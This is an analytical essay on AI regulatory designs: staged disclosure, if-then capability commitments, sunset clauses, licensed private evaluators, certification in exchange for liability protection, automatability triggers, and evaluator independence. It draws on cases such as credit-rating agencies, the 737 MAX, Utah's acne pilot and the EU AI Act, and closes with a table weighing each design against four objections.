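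The sequence answers the lost-benefits objection until the binding rules arrive, and it lets officials learn more about the technology before they have to write detailed rules. Its record is short and mixed. Amodei asked for binding rules about nine months after California passed its transparency law, but he cites the hacking ability of his own company's Mythos Preview as evidence, not anything that developers disclosed because of the new laws. Illinois's audit requirement is the closest American law has come to a second step. Congress has not acted, and Amodei worries that the early government measures are at least a year behind the technology. The sequence fails if legislators do nothing once the evidence arrives.

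### Duties that wait for a measured capability

In an if-then commitment, a legislature or company names a dangerous capability, a test for it, and a duty that follows if a model has it. Developers test each new model, and the duty takes effect only when a test finds the capability, immediately and without another vote. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo modelled is a similar design.

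Companies tried the idea first. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and with filters to block help with biological and similar weapons, because it could not rule out through testing that the model had reached the company's danger threshold. Customers could still use the model, so they lost little from the precaution. But Anthropic had to decide for itself how to handle the unclear test results. A law of this kind would have to state whether an unclear result triggers the duty.

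A company can also rewrite its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training stronger models if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals carried on. Because voluntary commitments are easy to correct, companies can easily abandon them just when they become hard to keep.

The same design can also loosen a duty. In Utah's acne pilot, according to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after the fact until the 500th, and then check only a weekly sample. Patients benefit from the start, and supervision gets cheaper as the evidence grows.

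These numbers are better suited to acne than to heart disease. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an AI that can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A schedule like this also needs a limit on errors, because otherwise supervision would be relaxed after enough patients, however many mistakes the physicians found. It is too early to judge the pilot's results.

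### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Most laws stay in force until opponents win a vote to repeal them, but a rule with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a second vote to keep it. The clause is meant to limit entrenchment and lost benefits, which both grow the longer an unneeded rule lasts.

However, legislators often renew laws that are due to expire. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on a schedule since 1977 and has abolished about 40 outright, but most survive with changes to their powers.

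A high renewal rate removes most of the benefit of an expiry date. Suppose a rule expires every two years and the danger it was meant to prevent turns out not to exist. The rule will last four years on average if legislators still renew it half the time, and 20 years if they renew it nine times in ten.

Expiry can also remove rules that people want. Congress let its assault weapons ban lapse in 2004, when a powerful lobby opposed renewal. In September 2025, a widely supported law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. A sunset clause in an AI safety law would give the industry a fixed date on which to bargain for weaker terms, in a legislature where blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

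Renewal votes would be more useful if legislators had evidence of whether the laws worked. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, complains that many state AI laws lack both sunset clauses and adequate support for collecting that evidence. His example is proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. The reminders might help, or people might learn to ignore them. A legislature that set an expiry date without funding a study would still have to guess whether to renew the law.

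### Private evaluators under public licence

Governments could also set the goal and let private firms compete to find the cheapest way of checking it. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, call this a regulatory market. Clark, the future Anthropic co-founder, then worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. In their design:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
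2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every AI company in the field must hire one of them, and may switch.
4. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Clark and Hadfield hope the prospect of profit will attract engineers who would never join a government agency, which would partly solve the knowledge problem. Officials would also need to watch only perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. But these regulators might compete for customers by being lenient.

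This has happened before with American credit-rating agencies. Investors originally paid them, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Government rules required the ratings, and regulators shielded the agencies from lawsuits over the ratings' accuracy. Clark and Hadfield cite research finding that Standard & Poor's recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

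Clark and Hadfield also examine the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing's own employees. A 2015 investigation found that one inspector, responsible for overseeing nearly 400 of these delegated checkers, had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield argue that an independent evaluator would have had less of a conflict of interest. That is probably true, but the evaluator would have needed the support of the agency's managers, and an earlier investigation had found them overriding their own staff's efforts to hold Boeing accountable.

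Medical devices are a more hopeful case. Since 2017, a manufacturer has been able to hire one private auditor whose report regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept. The regulators sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Having one audit instead of five should help small firms most. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which shows that companies like the single audit, but not that the devices became safer.

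Paying evaluators a bounty for each unsafe AI developer they catch can discourage them from testing properly. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a formal model in which developers see how good their evaluator is before they decide how safe to be. As an invented example, suppose that testing a developer properly costs an evaluator an extra $1 million, and that the government pays the evaluator $5 million for each unsafe developer it catches. Developers that face a good evaluator behave safely, so the evaluator earns no bounty and loses its $1 million. Evaluators therefore stop testing properly, and developers go back to taking risks.

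Bova and colleagues recommend paying every evaluator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. If the payment is $2 million per developer, a careful evaluator keeps $1 million after its costs. A careless one keeps the full $2 million if nobody notices its failure and gets nothing if somebody does. Careful testing therefore earns more only if the government discovers more than half of the failures. Private evaluators reduce officials' work, but officials still need enough skill to notice when an evaluator has missed something.

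Such a market could also be premature under this model. If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning is large, the model's payoffs imply that unregulated developers will race unsafely unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 78%. They would jointly do better by being safe whenever the risk exceeds about 33%. Below 33%, effective evaluators would slow developers down without benefiting the industry. The public might still gain, because these payoffs leave out harm to people outside the industry.

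Competing regulators may have too few customers at the frontier. Clark and Hadfield concede that a market with only two or three AI companies could hardly support several regulators, and only about five developers are at the frontier.

### Legal protection in exchange for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) adapts the idea by making participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own published standards. A developer that wanted certification would choose one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer under tort law, the general law of injury. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm that the developer caused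 through its own use of a model.

Ball compares AI with the telephone network. Nobody can sue the phone company when a fraudster uses its lines, and he thinks holding developers responsible for everything people do with machine intelligence would be similarly unworkable. Critics of early rules should prefer his design to licensing, because a developer that finds it too expensive can decline to take part.

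His remedy for lenient certification is that the commission can revoke a private body's licence if it finds the body negligent, in which case all of the body's clients lose their protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. But if one body certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence over one developer's failure would also expose the other two to lawsuits, and officials might hesitate. Clark and Hadfield report that the threat to withdraw a rating agency's approval similarly lost credibility because so many financial rules had come to depend on the ratings.

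California has considered part of the bargain. The 2025 version of its bill SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Fathom, an organisation Ball was affiliated with, backed the bill, but it stalled that year, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. By January 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

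The version that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 keeps the evaluators but drops the reward. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire an evaluator, and an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. The state has until January 2028 to publish the criteria for evaluators. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, in a law that Fathom (2026) welcomed.

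Ball's proposal that developers accept oversight in return for protection therefore remains untested. Californian developers may still seek an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but those that most need checking have the least reason to seek one.

### Waiting until software can do the compliance work

Some safety rules might become cheap to comply with if legislators waited for better tools. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over much of the work of testing models, writing reports, monitoring for incidents and corresponding with regulators. Legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only when software can do most of that work, which O'Keefe and Frazier call an automatability trigger. They agree on this design even though O'Keefe generally leans toward regulation and Frazier against it.

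One example is a law against exporting certain models' weights without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, compared with using the internet alone. Measuring that increase in a trial with volunteers would be expensive. If 10% of volunteers succeeded at a harmless substitute task without the model and 15% succeeded with it, researchers would need nearly 1,400 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large developer could pay for such a trial more easily than a small one.

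The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every covered firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could check. At that price, it would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training a covered model, so the design is an unusually direct answer to the objection that regulation entrenches incumbents.

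If dangerous models are rare, a test with a 1% error rate can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. Among 1,000 models of which one is dangerous, the test would probably flag that one and about ten harmless ones. Somebody would have to examine all 11, so developers whose models were wrongly flagged would still face human review.

The larger problem is that the rule starts when compliance becomes cheap, which may be long after the danger arrives. An official under pressure from the industry could also keep the rule from starting by repeatedly finding that no test was good enough, which would be a simple form of regulatory capture. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that software cannot remove every burden. It can't guard a building or shorten a waiting period. Automation would therefore do little about the main drawback of pacing, or of any pre-release approval with a fixed delay.

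### Keeping evaluators independent

Nearly all of these designs depend on somebody who can examine a developer's work and report bad news. Capture can begin when the developer helps fund that examination. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the July 2026 accident there. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR's findings were embarrassing to OpenAI, and none of this proves that it softened them. But an evaluator is in a weak position if it can't afford to investigate a company without a gift from that company.

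California's new law lets developers pay evaluators at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. An evaluator can still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is strict. Legislators could remove that worry by collecting a levy from all large developers, as New York does to fund its regulator, and having a public office choose and pay the evaluators.

That office would need its own experts. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an official estimate that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. At $500,000 per specialist, that would pay for 10 to 20 people. This is little compared with what the leading developers spend, and a state that tried to save money on it could leave its experts overstretched,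 like the aviation inspector with nearly 400 people to watch.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover the evaluators' own careers and investments. Under AB 1405, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a financial interest that would impair their independence, according to CalMatters. They also may not punish employees for specified whistleblowing. Ball suggests that private regulators' staff could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, that people who had recently worked in the industry could be barred from the boards, or that the law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. Each of these rules shrinks an already small pool of qualified people, so a legislature that adopted all of them might leave the evaluators independent but without the expertise they need.

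Evaluators also need the right to publish. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created an office to review the rating agencies every year, but its public reports do not name the agencies that broke the rules, so investors can't avoid the offenders. SB 813 lets evaluators remove trade secrets and security details from the reports they file, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator could then check whether a company had used secrecy to hide a bad result. That kind of concealment is also the main worry about Anthropic's power to redact METR's reports.

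### Whether rules ever loosen

Critics can reply that governments seldom relax a rule once it is in force, even if all these designs work on paper. Dickinson blames what administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts, legislatures and presidents have required so many analyses and reviews that American agencies take years to write a rule, and their lawyers draft it with possible lawsuits in mind. The same procedures make the rule slow to correct, so a rule about a fast-moving technology may be out of date.

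His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to target hackers who broke into sensitive computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once every office had such computers, employers and prosecutors could argue that someone who used a work computer against company policy had "exceeded authorized access" and broken federal law. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021, by six votes to three.

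Congress revisited this statute but broadened it, which supports the critics' fear. But the harm came from a vague phrase that judges had to interpret, yet Dickinson elsewhere recommends broad wording because courts can adapt it. A narrower definition in 1986 might have done less harm.

Dickinson's alternative is to rely on general law and allow new technologies by default until they cause harm. This avoids guessing about the future, but as he acknowledges, citing the legal economist Louis Kaplow, lawyers find it harder to predict how a court will apply a broad standard than a precise rule. A small developer can tell without hiring anyone whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, but it may need expensive advice on whether it has taken "reasonable care".

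Ball is also wary of central regulators, yet he rejects this solution for frontier models. He points out that judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first real AI standards, in whatever order accident cases reached them. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

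The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample to the claim that rules don't loosen. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay. The duties would begin once technical standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for most systems, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and agreed on those two dates as fixed start dates.

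Evidence supports both explanations for the delay. Companies had lobbied hard for it, and people whom recruitment software rejects unfairly will wait 16 more months for protection. But the standards bodies had also missed their deadlines, so companies could not know in detail what compliance would involve. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but the EU left those duties in force. A captured legislature would probably have given the industry more. The delay looks like a reasonable correction that also suited the lobbyists, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require proof that it went against the public interest.

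Critics of rigid rules tend to overlook that the postponement put companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. They spent money sooner than they had to, and companies that ignored the deadline did better. If legislators often move dates, firms will learn to wait. This may be why negotiators preferred fixed dates to a trigger. Automatability triggers could create the same problem, because they would leave every firm guessing when its duties would begin.

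It also matters that the EU acted before the high-risk duties applied. Colorado similarly postponed its 2024 law on important automated decisions before it took effect. Airline regulation, by contrast, lasted 40 years once airlines had adapted to it. Legislators seem to find a rule easiest to revise before companies have paid to comply with it and consultants have built businesses on it. They could use that period by delaying a law's start and requiring a review a few months before it takes effect.

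### When cheap means weak

People who fear a catastrophe complain instead that a precaution mild enough to satisfy every critic may not prevent much. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

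The precaution seems to have made Moonshot's model little less useful. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that in early December the model led all open-weight models on a broad index of capabilities. The precaution needed no regulator and put no burden on competitors. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the model's gain in hacking ability over its predecessor, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing material back in. Nobody has measured how many attacks the change prevents.

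SB 813 has a similar weakness, since developers can ignore it. Sunset clauses, automatability triggers and voluntary certification all limit the harm from a mistaken rule partly by making useful rules easier to escape. Ball's legal protection could reduce safety if certified developers became less careful than they had been under the threat of lawsuits.

Weak measures are worth having when they make stronger ones quicker to adopt. Trained evaluators, a tested reporting system and an agreed method of measuring models' hacking ability would save months if a government suddenly needed them. Weak measures do harm if legislators treat them as sufficient. A transparency rule, for example, can uncover a dangerous model without giving anyone the power to stop it.

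### The designs against the four objections

Size limits can reduce entrenchment under any of these designs, so the table leaves them out.

| Design | Entrenchment | Regulatory capture | Lost benefits | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, then binding rules | Low cost at first | Companies write their own safety frameworks | No delay until binding rules arrive | Depends on whether reports cover present harms |
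| If-then commitments | Burden falls on developers of the most capable models | Companies can lobby over the test and the threshold | No delay below the threshold | Tests can cover present harms too |
| Staged relaxation, as in Utah | Newcomers start under the strictest supervision | Companies may press for early relaxation | Benefits begin at once, under supervision | Hardly applies, since the design deals with AI already in use |
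| Sunset clauses | Shorter-lived, if legislators let the rule lapse | Lobbyists get a fixed date to bargain over | Unneeded delays can end | Each renewal takes up legislators' time again |
| Licensed private evaluators | One audit may serve several markets, but scarce evaluators can charge more | Evaluators may please the companies that hire them | Depends on how fast evaluators work | Governments can set goals for present harms |
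| Certification for legal protection | Optional, though customers may insist on it | Officials may hesitate to revoke a large evaluator's licence | No compulsory wait | Ball would cover bias only with matching legal protection |
| Automatability triggers | Price cap protects small firms | An official can keep postponing the start | Cheaper paperwork, but no shorter waiting periods | Could apply to bias audits as well |
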